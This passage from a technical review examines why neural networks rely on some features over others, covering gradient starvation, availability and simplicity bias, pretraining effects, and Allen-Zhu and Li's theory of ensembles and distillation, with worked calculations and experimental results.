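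The analysis includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that gives training a definite end point. Without it, the weights of a model that can separate its training data perfectly would grow for ever. If c is the size of the penalty, the final response to feature j is

z_j = (s_j² / c) × the sum of u·q over all examples.

The response to a feature depends on how much error remains in the examples that contain it. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i reduces the final response to j.

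The paper's main theorem establishes this for a minimal case with two features, the first stronger than the second. Each feature belongs mostly to its own example, with a small overlap δ. Because the second example contains a little of the first feature, strengthening that feature makes the network more confident about the second example. This reduces the remaining error on that example, which is the main source of the response to the second feature. The first example has a smaller opposing effect, but the theorem shows that it never outweighs this reduction. In a numerical illustration with a much larger overlap of 0.6, raising the first feature's strength from 2 to 6 while keeping the second at 2 also increased the response to the first and reduced the response to the second.

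The theorem is narrower than the name "gradient starvation" might suggest. It compares end points of training and does not cover which feature the network learns first. The definition sets no minimum size, so even a tiny reduction counts as starvation. According to the paper, the effects should be serious only when the features differ greatly in strength and the network couples them.

The theorem also doesn't describe how a network divides its response between redundant features. In the worked example, multiplying each input by its label always gives the same row, (2, 1). Singular value decomposition of a table of these rows finds only one direction with nonzero strength, a mixture of both features. Two properties that always occur together in the same proportions therefore count as a single feature. The theorem applies more naturally to features whose proportions vary between examples, like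 headlights and wheels in a varied set of photographs.

The paper's two-moons experiment goes beyond the theorem because it uses an ordinary network with 500 hidden units. The network must separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. In one version, no straight line can separate the groups, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line separates the groups by a narrow margin of 0.1, and the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. It no longer needed the vertical coordinate to separate the groups, and because the points had barely moved, it is hard to attribute the change to that coordinate becoming harder to learn.

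The researchers tried training for longer, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), batch normalization (rescaling the activations) and the Adam optimizer. None of these produced a curved boundary, but a penalty on the logits, which they call spectral decoupling, did. The boundaries they show are averages over ten runs with different points and starting weights, so the result does not depend on a single unusual run.

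The vertical coordinate could not separate the groups by itself in this experiment, so it was not redundant. It could only have made the boundary more robust. The experiment still resembles the case of a car classifier that can label every training photograph correctly from the wheels and would gain only robustness from also learning the headlights.

### Slow learning or permanent neglect

*Gradient Starvation* says in its abstract that the neglected features "fail to be discovered", but its conclusion says only that starvation could slow down their learning. Both can be right, depending on how training proceeds.

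With the cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, q never reaches zero, so the weaker feature in the worked example keeps improving. In logistic regression, training about a hundred times as long raises the model's confidence from 99% to 99.99% and the probability from the weaker feature alone from 71.5% to 86%. But the weaker feature alone reaches 99% only when it supplies a logit of 4.60, which requires a total logit of 23. With a fixed step size, this takes about 90 million times as long as reaching 99% with both features. The limit that Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived also rises towards 100% as training continues, and just as slowly. For a feature present in a tenth of the examples, the limit reaches 99% only when the network's probability of error on the common feature is about 10⁻²⁰.

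With separate paths, the weaker feature would reach 99% by itself only at a total logit of about 42,000. The remaining error would then be far too small to represent in a computer's usual number formats. In theory the feature is still being learned slowly, but nobody could train long enough to see it.

The optimizer changes these waiting times. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so its steps don't shrink in proportion to q. In logistic regression, this gives both weights almost identical steps. The stronger feature then contributes twice as much to the logit as the weaker one, instead of four times as much, and the weaker feature alone gives a probability of 82% when the full model gives 99%. But Adam did not help in the two-moons experiment, and the cats-and-dogs network was trained with Adam and still failed on unaltered pictures.

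Some losses do remove the training signal completely. The hinge loss, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* compares with cross-entropy, is zero once y·f reaches 1, and learning then stops. In the logistic regression example, the weaker feature would permanently keep its fifth of that total. Squared error, with y as the target, gives the same result. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained with squared error may be more robust because they do not undergo gradient starvation. That is plausible for their perpendicular directions, which evolve independently under squared error in the NTK regime, but this independence does not help two redundant features that share one direction.

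Weight decay can leave the weaker feature permanently underlearned, even with cross-entropy. In logistic regression, with a penalty of (c/2)(w₁² + w₂²) and c ≈ 0.011, the model's confidence settles at 99%. The weaker feature alone then gives only 71.5% confidence, however long training continues, whereas it would give 96% if the model were trained without the stronger feature.

Separate paths again give a more extreme result. With weight decay, the product p in a path grows at the rate 2p(s·q − c), so it grows only while s·q is greater than c. If c = 0.02, the stronger path stops growing when 2q = 0.02, where the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%. For the weaker path, s·q is then only 0.01, which is less than c, so weight decay shrinks that path's product to zero. If the weaker feature had been the only one, its path would have survived and stopped growing at q = 0.02, where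 the model gives the right answer a probability of 98%.

This also suggests how a feature could become less decodable than it was before training. In the fully connected linear network, training increases each hidden unit's incoming weights only in the ratio 2 to 1, while weight decay removes any part of the random starting weights that doesn't fit that ratio, so every hidden unit ends up computing a multiple of 2x₁ + x₂. A vanishing gradient alone can't explain the drop in decodability, because a weight that receives no gradient keeps its starting value.

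Hermann and Lampinen tested probes on inputs where the two features vary independently. On such inputs, the sum takes the values 5, 3, −3 and −5. Its sign always gives x₁, but x₂ is positive at 5 and −3 and negative at 3 and −5, so no linear probe can decode x₂ with more than 75% accuracy. Before training, a linear probe could have decoded both features perfectly from two hidden units with random weights. Training has therefore made x₂ harder to decode, although the network still uses it for a fifth of its logit. Something similar may have happened to shape in AlexNet, but the example only shows that it is possible.

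Examples whose labels the dominant feature predicts wrongly can lead the network to learn a second feature, as in the networks that Hermann and Lampinen tracked over time, but only if the network does not memorize those examples. A memorized example has a small q, however the network got it right, so it no longer helps the network much in learning any feature.

Every exception increases the weight of a reliable second feature, whereas a detail peculiar to one example gains weight only from that example. With 50 exceptions, the shared feature gets up to 50 times as many increases as each memorized detail, and with 8,000 it gets up to 8,000 times as many. This may be why Paren's networks learned to use the more reliable feature when they had 80,000 or more examples. Allen-Zhu and Li give memorization a similar role in their explanation.

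*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) applies this reasoning to transformers. The fully connected layers can memorize the training set before the attention layers, which determine what each position in the input draws on, have learned the correct structure. The paper proves that the gradient reaching the attention layers has an upper limit proportional to the square root of the loss. If the loss falls from 1 to 0.0001 and nothing else changes, the limit becomes a hundred times smaller. However, the limit also depends on how sharply the fully connected layers respond to small changes in their input, which can increase during training. The paper studies grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. This late learning is evidence that memorization does not always remove the signal permanently.

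A feature can be learned slowly without being starved, though. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the term for transformers that learn syntax sooner than meaning. It assumes that the loss curves much more sharply in the directions that matter for syntax, so that these directions dominate the gradient and progress in the others is much slower. But it approximates the loss by a quadratic function, in which the error in each of these directions shrinks at its own rate. Removing the syntactic directions would therefore not make the network learn meaning faster at a given step size. By the definition used here, this is a difference in learning speed and not suppression of one feature by another.

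### Neurons that lose their direction early

A network can also fail to learn something while its errors are still large. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and very small starting weights. At first the output is close to zero on every example, so the error signal is nearly constant. During this phase the hidden units barely grow, but their incoming weights turn towards a few directions determined by the data. By the time the units are large enough to affect the output, many point the same way.

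Boursier and Flammarion prove that this can stop a network from ever fitting its data. Their example is a regression task with three training points. The inputs are near −1, 0 and 1, and the targets are near 1, slightly above 0, and near 1. Two hidden units could fit this V shape. But when the starting weights are small enough, every unit that could raise the output either turns towards the same direction, in which it responds to all three points, or responds to none of them and never changes. Together the active units behave like one linear unit, so the network ends up with the best straight-line fit. If the targets were 1, 0.1 and 1, the line would be flat at 0.7, which is 0.6 too high for the middle point.

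This happens no matter how many hidden units the network has or how long it trains. The error on the middle point remains large, so the training signal has not disappeared. But the errors on the other two points cancel its effect on the aligned units, and no units remain in a direction that would let the network reduce the loss. In a larger example, a network that needed eight units to fit its data ended up equivalent to one with five.

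Early alignment is therefore a second way in which what a network learns first can limit what it learns later, but it needs a different fix from starvation. A larger error signal would help a starved feature, but it would not restore the missing directions in the three-point example, whereas larger or differently balanced starting weights could. The proof requires each unit's output weight to start at least as large as its incoming weights, and Boursier and Flammarion report that the network does fit the three points without this condition. They also use the fact that a ReLU unit receives no gradient if it responds to none of the data.

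It is not yet clear how much this matters for features that predict the same label. Boursier and Flammarion expect similar failures in classification, but leave the question open. Alignment also does not necessarily discard a redundant feature. In the worked example, the hidden units of a ReLU network would turn towards the direction (2, 1), or its opposite, and so keep both features in the same proportions as logistic regression.

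Neither mechanism explains which of two equally strong features a network will rely on more. With separate paths, for example, the starting weights set the ratio between two such features, and training does not change it.

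## The view that the easiest feature to extract wins

Gradient starvation describes how a feature that gets ahead can hold the others back, but not why it gets ahead. In the worked examples, one feature had larger values or appeared more often. According to the availability view, networks rely most on the feature they can extract most easily, even over a more predictive one if the difference in availability is large enough. This view is compatible with gradient starvation, but adds the prediction that networks should rely more on a feature if it becomes easier to extract while its relation to the label stays the same.

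### Two features with adjustable availability

Hermann and colleagues tested this with the synthetic cues described earlier, two numbers that each have the same sign as the label with a chosen probability. Each number multiplies a fixed random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the network receives the sum of the two resulting vectors as its input.

The researchers controlled availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies a feature's vector by a constant, which has the same effect as giving the feature larger values or repeating it many times. Nesting passes the vector through one or more layers of a random network, so a classifier has to undo those layers to recover the feature. Neither changes how well the feature predicts the label. If the features differ only in amplification, a linear calculation can recover both exactly, so a network that neglects one still has access to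 the information in both.

Hermann and colleagues call the more available feature the shortcut and the other the core feature, but nothing in these data makes either one spurious. The results therefore apply equally to two genuine features and to a genuine feature paired with a spurious one.

To measure reliance, they gave the trained network 900 inputs covering a grid of combinations of the two numbers, and compared its predictions with the sign of each number. The reliance score is +1 if the predictions depend only on the more available feature, −1 if they depend only on the other, and 0 if they depend equally on both. Shortcut bias is this score minus the score of the best possible classifier, which they found by linear discriminant analysis.

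The subtraction is needed because the best classifier weights the features equally only if they are equally predictive. The noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.6, so the best weights are proportional to μ₁ − 0.6μ₂ and μ₂ − 0.6μ₁. If the features are right 85% and 90% of the time, μ₁ ≈ 1.04 and μ₂ ≈ 1.28, and the better feature should get about 2.5 times the weight of the other. If the weaker feature is right only 78% of the time, it should get almost no weight. Below that, its weight should be negative, because it is more useful for cancelling the shared noise than as a cue.

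The main experiments used networks with eight layers of 128 ReLU units, trained on 3,200 examples. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more heavily on the more available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. In one example, the shortcut bias was 0.53. The pattern was similar when the researchers changed the noise correlation to 0.4 or 0.8.

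The bias was also larger in deeper networks when one feature was amplified 64 times as much as the other but was only 85% predictive. Among networks with two hidden layers, those with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than those with linear units. As expected, networks also relied more on a feature under a shallow transformation than on one nested under several layers.

These networks preferred one feature even though Hermann and colleagues trained them with squared error, which Pezeshki and colleagues suggested might help. The preference is therefore not specific to the cross-entropy loss.

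To test this on images, they drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18 to classify the pictures. When both features were 90% predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size relative to the square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. Wolff and Wolff had already found that networks favour features that cover more pixels. The new result is that size can outweigh a difference in predictivity, at least for coloured shapes on a plain background.

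### What the theory explains

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on the neural tangent kernel. This explanation treats a very wide network with one hidden layer as a kernel, a fixed function that scores how similar two inputs are. The network's output is then a combination of the kernel's eigenfunctions, the basic patterns the network can learn. The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

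In the researchers' set-up, the kernel has one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue for a linear network and two for a ReLU network. They then ask how the learned function would change if one feature's amplification changed slightly. They measure the alignment between the old and new functions, and call the network biased if this alignment is more sensitive to one feature than to the other.

In linear networks, they prove that the two sensitivities are always equal. In ReLU networks, writing a for a feature's amplification, the difference between the sensitivities is proportional to

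(a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ × (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²).

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of a and μ. A feature with 85% predictivity would need about 1.24 times the amplification of one with 90% predictivity to overtake it. Availability and predictivity are separate properties, but more of one can make up for less of the other.

Hermann and colleagues argue that the "strength" of a feature in *Gradient Starvation* mixes availability with predictivity. A feature's strength increases if its values become larger, but also if they agree with the label more consistently. We therefore can't use a theorem about strength to determine whether a network neglects a feature because it is hard to extract or because it is less informative. This criticism doesn't make the theorem wrong, and Hermann and colleagues' own formula also multiplies the two properties together. But an experimenter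 has to vary them separately to find out whether availability matters.

The theory has serious limits. It assumes that the features have almost no noise, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Its result for linear networks is also weaker than it seems. With only one eigenfunction, changing the amplification can rescale the learned function but not alter its shape. The alignment measure ignores scale, so it would show no bias however unequally the network weighted the two features. The eigenfunction does weight them unequally. If two features are equally predictive and one has twice the amplification, that feature contributes four times as much to the output, the same 80/20 split as in the earlier logistic regression example.

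Linear networks were nearly unbiased in the simulations for a different reason, which is that each feature made errors of its own, so there was only one best set of weights. In that case, amplifying a feature reduces the weight it needs and changes how fast a linear network reaches the best weights, but not how much it ends up relying on that feature. This finding does not carry over to fully redundant features, because many sets of weights then fit the data equally well, and the network can permanently rely more on the feature it learns faster at first.

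For ReLU networks, the theorem gives the direction of the bias but predicts only a tiny effect. The two sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth. Under the approximate kernel, doubling the amplification of one of two equal features changes the alignment by only about one part in four million. The theorem therefore does little to explain the large biases in the trained networks, especially the deep ones. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the availability view than the theory.

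### Features shared by most of the data

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the same kind of theory but find that linear networks do favour some features. They assume the data form clusters, most of which share an easy feature, while a few small clusters contain the exceptions. In Waterbirds, for example, the large clusters would be waterbirds over water and landbirds over land.

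The eigenfunctions that correspond to large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. They can also have more influence after training. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on the direction of a cluster containing a share π of the data is

π / (v + π),

where v is the average variance within the clusters. Suppose two large clusters each contain 47.5% of the data and two small ones each contain 2.5%. If v = 0, every direction gets a weight of 1. If v = 0.1, the weights are about 0.83 for the large clusters and 0.20 for the small ones. If v = 1, they are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Lim and colleagues conclude that the assumption of almost no noise hid this effect in the earlier theory.

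The disagreement with Hermann and colleagues is partly about what counts as bias. Lim and colleagues derive the weights that minimize a linear function's squared error on the training distribution. These weights reflect how common each cluster is, and Hermann and colleagues would subtract this part when calculating shortcut bias. So a network can neglect a minority of examples without making a statistical mistake. Rare genuine features, such as headlights, could get little weight for the same reason, even if they are easy to detect.

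### Simple and complex features

Amplification makes a feature larger, but some features are hard to use because their relation to the label is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible from that feature alone. In the simplest case, one class has positive values and the other negative, so a single threshold separates them. In harder cases, the classes occupy alternating bands, or slabs, so a feature with five slabs needs four thresholds and one with seven needs six.

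Each input had 50 such features, one simple and the rest complex, and each determined the label by itself. To see which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced some features' values with values drawn at random from other examples. Randomizing the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomizing all the complex features did not affect the answers, and it barely changed the distribution of logits in the networks for which they plotted it. A wide network still relied on a single simple feature when there were 249 complex ones.

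When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data. The networks could learn the complex features, so the simple one must have suppressed their use.

The researchers found the same pattern with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph made no difference. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits. This experiment is closer to the case of genuine features than most experiments on spurious cues, because both parts of the image show real objects and the training data contain no exceptions to the pairing. But like the other randomization tests, it measures only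 which features the networks used, so they may still have represented something about the vehicles.

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature and one three-slab feature. The network learns a large weight for the simple feature, while its weights for the three-slab feature stay close to their random starting values. In the three-slab feature, one class has the value 0 and the other has the values −1 and +1, which also average to 0, so the weights on this feature get almost no consistent push in either direction at the start of training. The theorem holds even if the simple feature separates the classes by a much smaller margin than the three-slab feature does.

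A simple feature can also win when it is less reliable than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while every complex feature always did. Six fully connected networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only 94.0% to 94.9% on new data. They relied only on the simple feature, so they must have memorized most of its exceptions. This fits the earlier explanation of how memorization removes the training signal. Paren's networks did better with more data, so the outcome probably depends on the number of examples and the feature's complexity.

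Counting straight pieces works for features that an experimenter has designed, but nobody knows how to count them for a natural feature such as a dog's ears. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers lacked a general definition of a feature and so relied on partly artificial datasets.

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer. These features are directions in the network's activations, which is a different sense of the word from the one used here. The researchers counted a feature as simple if linear probes could read it from most layers, and as complex if it appeared only near the end of the network. The simple features included detectors for grass,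 sky and lines, while the complex ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs.

Complex features tended to emerge later in training (the correlation between a feature's complexity and how late it became decodable was close to 0.5). By the end of training, the network's answers depended mostly on simple features, consistent with the availability view, but this pattern was absent after the first of 90 passes through the data. The most important features also became simpler as training continued, meaning that probes could read them from earlier layers. A feature's simplicity in a trained network may therefore be partly a result of the network's reliance on it, as well as a cause. The study also covers only features that the network learned, so it does not show which others the network might have learned if those had been absent.

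### How pretraining changes availability

A feature's availability depends on the network as well as on the input. Most networks in practical use are now pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned, that is, trained further on a particular task. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that pretrained networks can have entirely different biases from those trained from random weights.

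In a clear example, Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats on photographs in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. When trained from random weights, the network used both animal and colour. It recognized about 94% of the dogs, whether light or dark, but also classified about 77% of the light-coloured cats as dogs. In effect, it mostly recognized cats only when they were dark. When the network was instead pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many photographs of dogs and cats, its answers matched the true labels more closely than they matched this rule. The images, labels and architecture were the same, so the change came from pretraining.

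Pretraining doesn't always make a network use the intended feature, even if the network represents it well. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) discusses an example involving the language model BERT. After fine-tuning to predict whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In its training data, one sentence did imply the other in 90% of such overlapping pairs, but not in the other 10%. BERT made this error even though probes can recover who does what to whom from its activations with over 90% accuracy.

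Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining a language model needs before it prefers a grammatical feature to a superficial one. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks in which two features each predicted every label. In every positive example of one task, the main verb ended in "-ing" and the word "the" came before "a". In the test sentences, the two features predicted opposite labels.

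Tasks with only one feature served as controls. Most models did almost perfectly on these even with little pretraining, except on two grammatical features that required about 100 million words of pretraining. The researchers excluded runs in which a model had not learned a feature, so the remaining results measure preference rather than ability.

When the grammatical feature and the superficial one both fitted all the labels, only the model pretrained on about 30 billion words consistently tended to use the grammatical one, and even that model often used the superficial one. The researchers also replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with ones whose labels only the grammatical feature fitted.

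| Words of pretraining | Share of such sentences at which the grammatical feature began to win overall |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The shift was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | The shift had already begun with none |

The results also depended on which features were compared. Most models relied little on sentence length and used the grammatical feature instead, even when the training data contained no exceptions. But they relied heavily on capitalization. "Superficial" features are therefore not all equally available to a language model.

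Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammatical features long before they learn to prefer them. The availability view could still be right even though the models were already able to extract the features. Near-perfect accuracy on a control task shows only that a model can learn a feature from thousands of examples, not how much training that took. A model can reach 100% accuracy on two features when one is much easier to learn, and pretraining may keep reducing that difference in difficulty after accuracy has stopped improving.

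### Can availability be measured in advance?

If the only evidence that a feature is available is that networks use it, then the claim that networks use the most available feature is true by definition. The claim can explain something only if researchers measure or manipulate availability independently of which feature the network uses.

The synthetic experiments meet this condition because the experimenters set the amplification themselves. It is harder to meet with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. The network relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. They concluded that the background must be more available, but this infers availability from which feature won. They then tested the explanation by altering the images. The network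 relied more on the bird when they enlarged the bird, or when they masked parts of the background, removed its colour or fine detail, or added noise to it. Changes to the background also affected an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 in which only the last layer was trained. These tests are better evidence, but they do not provide a way to compare the availability of birds and backgrounds beforehand.

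Lovering and colleagues measured availability in advance, beginning with small networks trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The easy feature was whether a sequence contained a 2. The feature that determined the label was sometimes just as easy (whether the sequence contained a 1) and sometimes much harder (for example, whether the first and last numbers were the same). At first the two features always occurred together. The researchers then replaced some of the training data with sequences that had only the easy feature, as evidence against relying on it.

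To measure how hard each feature was to learn, they calculated its description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who can see the inputs and has a model that improves as more values arrive. Features that the model learns quickly need few bits. This method trains the whole network, unlike a probe in the sense used here. The presence of a 1 took about 290 bits, and a match between the first and last numbers took almost 400,000. With the easy target, the network made no errors when exceptions made up 0.1% of the training data. With the hardest one, it failed even when a large share of the data were exceptions.

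The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. For each pair, they divided the description length of the easy feature by that of the intended one, and found the smallest share of exceptions that gave almost perfect results. The easier the intended feature was relative to the easy one, the fewer exceptions the models needed. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share of exceptions was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases, the ratio predicted the outcome better than the description length of either feature alone, which suggests that the models' choice depends on a feature's availability relative to its competitor. BERT and T5 could learn every intended feature in isolation, so their failures were not due to an inability to learn those features.

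When the intended feature was the easier one to extract, the models used it even with no exceptions in the training data. This is the most relevant result for redundant features, because the training labels did not favor either feature. Lovering and colleagues therefore argue that description length measures a model's bias towards some features over others. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) also proposes using probing to measure such biases.

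The evidence is still only a correlation, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest training a model to make a feature more extractable before fine-tuning it on the main task, then checking whether the model uses that feature more. The language models in this study and in Warstadt and colleagues' study are also small and old by current standards. The method also requires knowing which features to compare and having examples in which they differ. If wheels and windows appear together in every photograph, it can't measure their availability separately.

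Lim and colleagues propose a measure of a label's availability that requires only the network's kernel and a candidate set of labels, so one can calculate it before training. The measure is how closely the labels align with the kernel's eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues, which the network should learn fastest. It increased as expected when they enlarged a patch that served as an easy cue in images of digits. But in their experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, they chose the candidate labels from the trained network's predictions. For Waterbirds, this gave a label that was positive only for waterbirds over water. Its availability was only slightly higher than the true label's. The average difference was 0.015 with cross-entropy, with a reported spread of 0.045 over five runs, and 0.018 with squared error, with a spread of 0.008. Because the researchers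 chose the label to match the network's behaviour, this is weak evidence that availability can predict which feature wins.

The measure also failed in a case with several easy features. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in the Waterbirds images by 40% and trained ResNet-18 from random weights. They expected the background to have a higher availability score than the true label, but its score was consistently lower, and the network was slower to learn the background at first. The network's final predictions still matched the background more closely than the true label. The network had begun by classifying every picture as a landbird, which was correct for most of the training data and matched the true label more closely than the background. It came to rely on the background only later, perhaps because the background was right much more often than this initial rule. A measure of what a network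 learns first can therefore fail to identify what the network will eventually rely on.

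## The view that chance chooses among equally good features

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that when two features are equally easy to extract, a network's random starting weights determine which one it relies on. In their theory, all the competing features are genuine, such as the wheels and headlights of a car.

### One feature per class

Their simplest example has two classes and four features. Features v₁ and v₂ indicate the first class, while v₃ and v₄ indicate the second. In 80% of the examples of each class, both of its features appear at full strength. In the other 20%, only one does, and it is equally likely to be either. Every example also contains one feature from the other class at a tenth of full strength, much as a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes.

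Suppose a network first learns v₁ and v₃. It can classify the 80% of examples that show both features and the 10% that show only the learned one. For these examples, the probability of the wrong answer, q, soon becomes small, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% still contribute, but Allen-Zhu and Li argue that they are too few for the network to learn the missing features, so it memorizes them by their noise. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at about 90% because the memorized noise doesn't help with new examples.

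### How the starting weights pick the winner

In the network that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, each class has its own group of m hidden units. Before training, the random weights of each unit overlap slightly with each feature. The units use a smoothed ReLU, whose output is proportional to the fourth power of a small positive input and becomes a straight line for larger inputs. The gradient for a small overlap a is therefore proportional to its cube. With suitable units of time,

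a′ = S·a³, so 1/a² = 1/a₀² − 2St,

where a₀ is the starting overlap and S is the average, over the class's examples, of the fourth power of the feature's strength.

Suppose S = 1 for both features, and the largest starting overlaps are 0.011 for the wheels and 0.010 for the headlights. By the time the overlap with the wheels has grown to 1, the overlap with the headlights is 0.024, so the initial 10% difference has become a 42-fold difference. Once the network can classify the photographs confidently by the wheels, q falls and the overlap with the headlights stays roughly where it is.

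The diagonal linear network discussed earlier lacked this amplification because growth there was proportional to size, so the ratio between two equally strong features never changed. The amplification depends on the steep curve of the activation near zero. The proof allows other powers than four, if they are at least three. With a power of two, growth would again be proportional. Depth might have a similar effect in practical networks, since the strength of a path through three equal weights also grows faster than proportionally, but the theorem covers only a single layer of hidden units.

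### What the theorem covers

The formal version has k classes with two features each, all in perpendicular directions. Each input consists of k² patches. Each feature appears in a few patches, and the others contain only noise and very faint features. In a share μ of the examples, called single-view, one of the two features is much weaker than usual. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for large k, a trained network almost certainly classifies every training example correctly but misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new examples, or about half of the single-view ones. For almost every class, the starting weights determine which feature the network will miss.

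The proof does not apply directly to the two-class example. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the theorem can be modified for a fixed number of classes, such as two, by giving each class more features, so that each network learns some of them.

The theorem also assumes few exceptions. In its main setting, the training set contains about k^1.2 single-view examples, or k^0.2 per class. With 100 classes, that is two or three per class if we ignore the constants that the theorem leaves open, and a network could easily memorize so few. If a tenth of a large dataset lacked the wheels, the network might well learn the headlights from those photographs, just as Paren's networks learned the more reliable feature when they had enough exceptions. So the argument that a network misses features is strongest when photographs without the favoured feature are rare.

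### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks. If each network learns one of two features at random, the chance that all ten networks in an ensemble fail to learn the headlights is 1 in 1,024. The average therefore almost always responds to both features, even though each network responds to only one.

A single network can then learn both features by distillation, which means training it to reproduce the ensemble's output probabilities as well as the labels. An example of the first class may contain a faint trace of v₃. Some members of the ensemble detect the trace, so the ensemble's scores for the two classes are in the proportion 2 to 0.1. A network that has learned v₄ but not v₃ gives the second class a score of zero. It already predicts the right label, so the label provides almost no error signal. But its output still differs from the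 ensemble's, so distillation provides a large training signal even after the network has become confident. To match the ensemble on every example, the network has to detect both v₃ and v₄.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested these ideas on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table compares the theorem's bounds with the results for ResNet-34. Self-distillation trains a network to match the output of one other network of the same kind.

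| Model | Proven test error | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | 71.66% |
| Ensemble of ten | At most 0.001μ | 76.85% |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | At most 0.001μ | 73.74% |
| One network after self-distillation | At most 0.26μ | 73.14% |
| Ten networks trained as one sum | No result | 68.88% |

The last row shows that the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size. When the researchers added up the outputs of ten networks and trained them together as one large network, it did worse than a single ResNet-34, possibly because the ten networks then share an error signal, which shrinks for all of them as soon as one detects the wheels.

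The measured gains are much smaller than the theorem would imply if missing features were the main source of error. The ensemble removes only about 18% of a single network's errors. Distillation recovers 40% of the ensemble's gain, though 84% for one of the wider networks tested. Self-distillation should give about half the benefit of distillation from an ensemble, because a second network supplies about half of the missing features, but it gave between 66% and 93% of that benefit across the six architectures tested. Matching another network's probabilities probably also helps in some way unrelated to missing features.

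Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li fits the theory better. They distilled ten networks from the same ensemble and averaged their outputs. Averaging should add little if distillation has already taught each network most of the features. Averaging raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for networks trained on the labels.

The usual alternative explanation is that averaging cancels out random errors. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) explains the benefits of distilling from several networks this way. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that averaging can reduce the loss without improving accuracy. They also trained networks on inputs made of random numbers, with labels computed by another network or a linear function, and found almost no benefit from ensembles. In one case, accuracy was 80.3% for a single network and 79.6% for the ensemble. This is good evidence that different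 random seeds aren't enough to make an ensemble more accurate and that the structure of the data matters.

They also argue that there is little variance to remove, because the accuracy of the ten ResNet-34 networks had a standard deviation of only 0.43 percentage points. This argument is weaker, because two networks with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different photographs, and averaging could cancel those mistakes whether or not a missing feature caused them.

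### Evidence from inside the networks

If the theory is right, networks trained from different seeds should use different parts of a car to identify it. Allen-Zhu and Li made heat maps of the regions that ten ResNet-34 networks used in some car photographs, and the regions differed between networks. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, but it consists of a few illustrations, and a heat map can't show that a network would fail if only the other parts were visible. Testing that would require photographs in which the part the network uses is covered.

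They also tested whether one network's intermediate activations contain several sufficient sets of features. They froze the lower layers of a trained ResNet and trained new upper layers on only some of the channels (the separate activation maps that a convolutional layer produces).

| Input to the eight new networks | Average single network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 channels | 76.12% | 79.63% |
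| A different eighth of the channels for each network | 69.21% | 78.20% |
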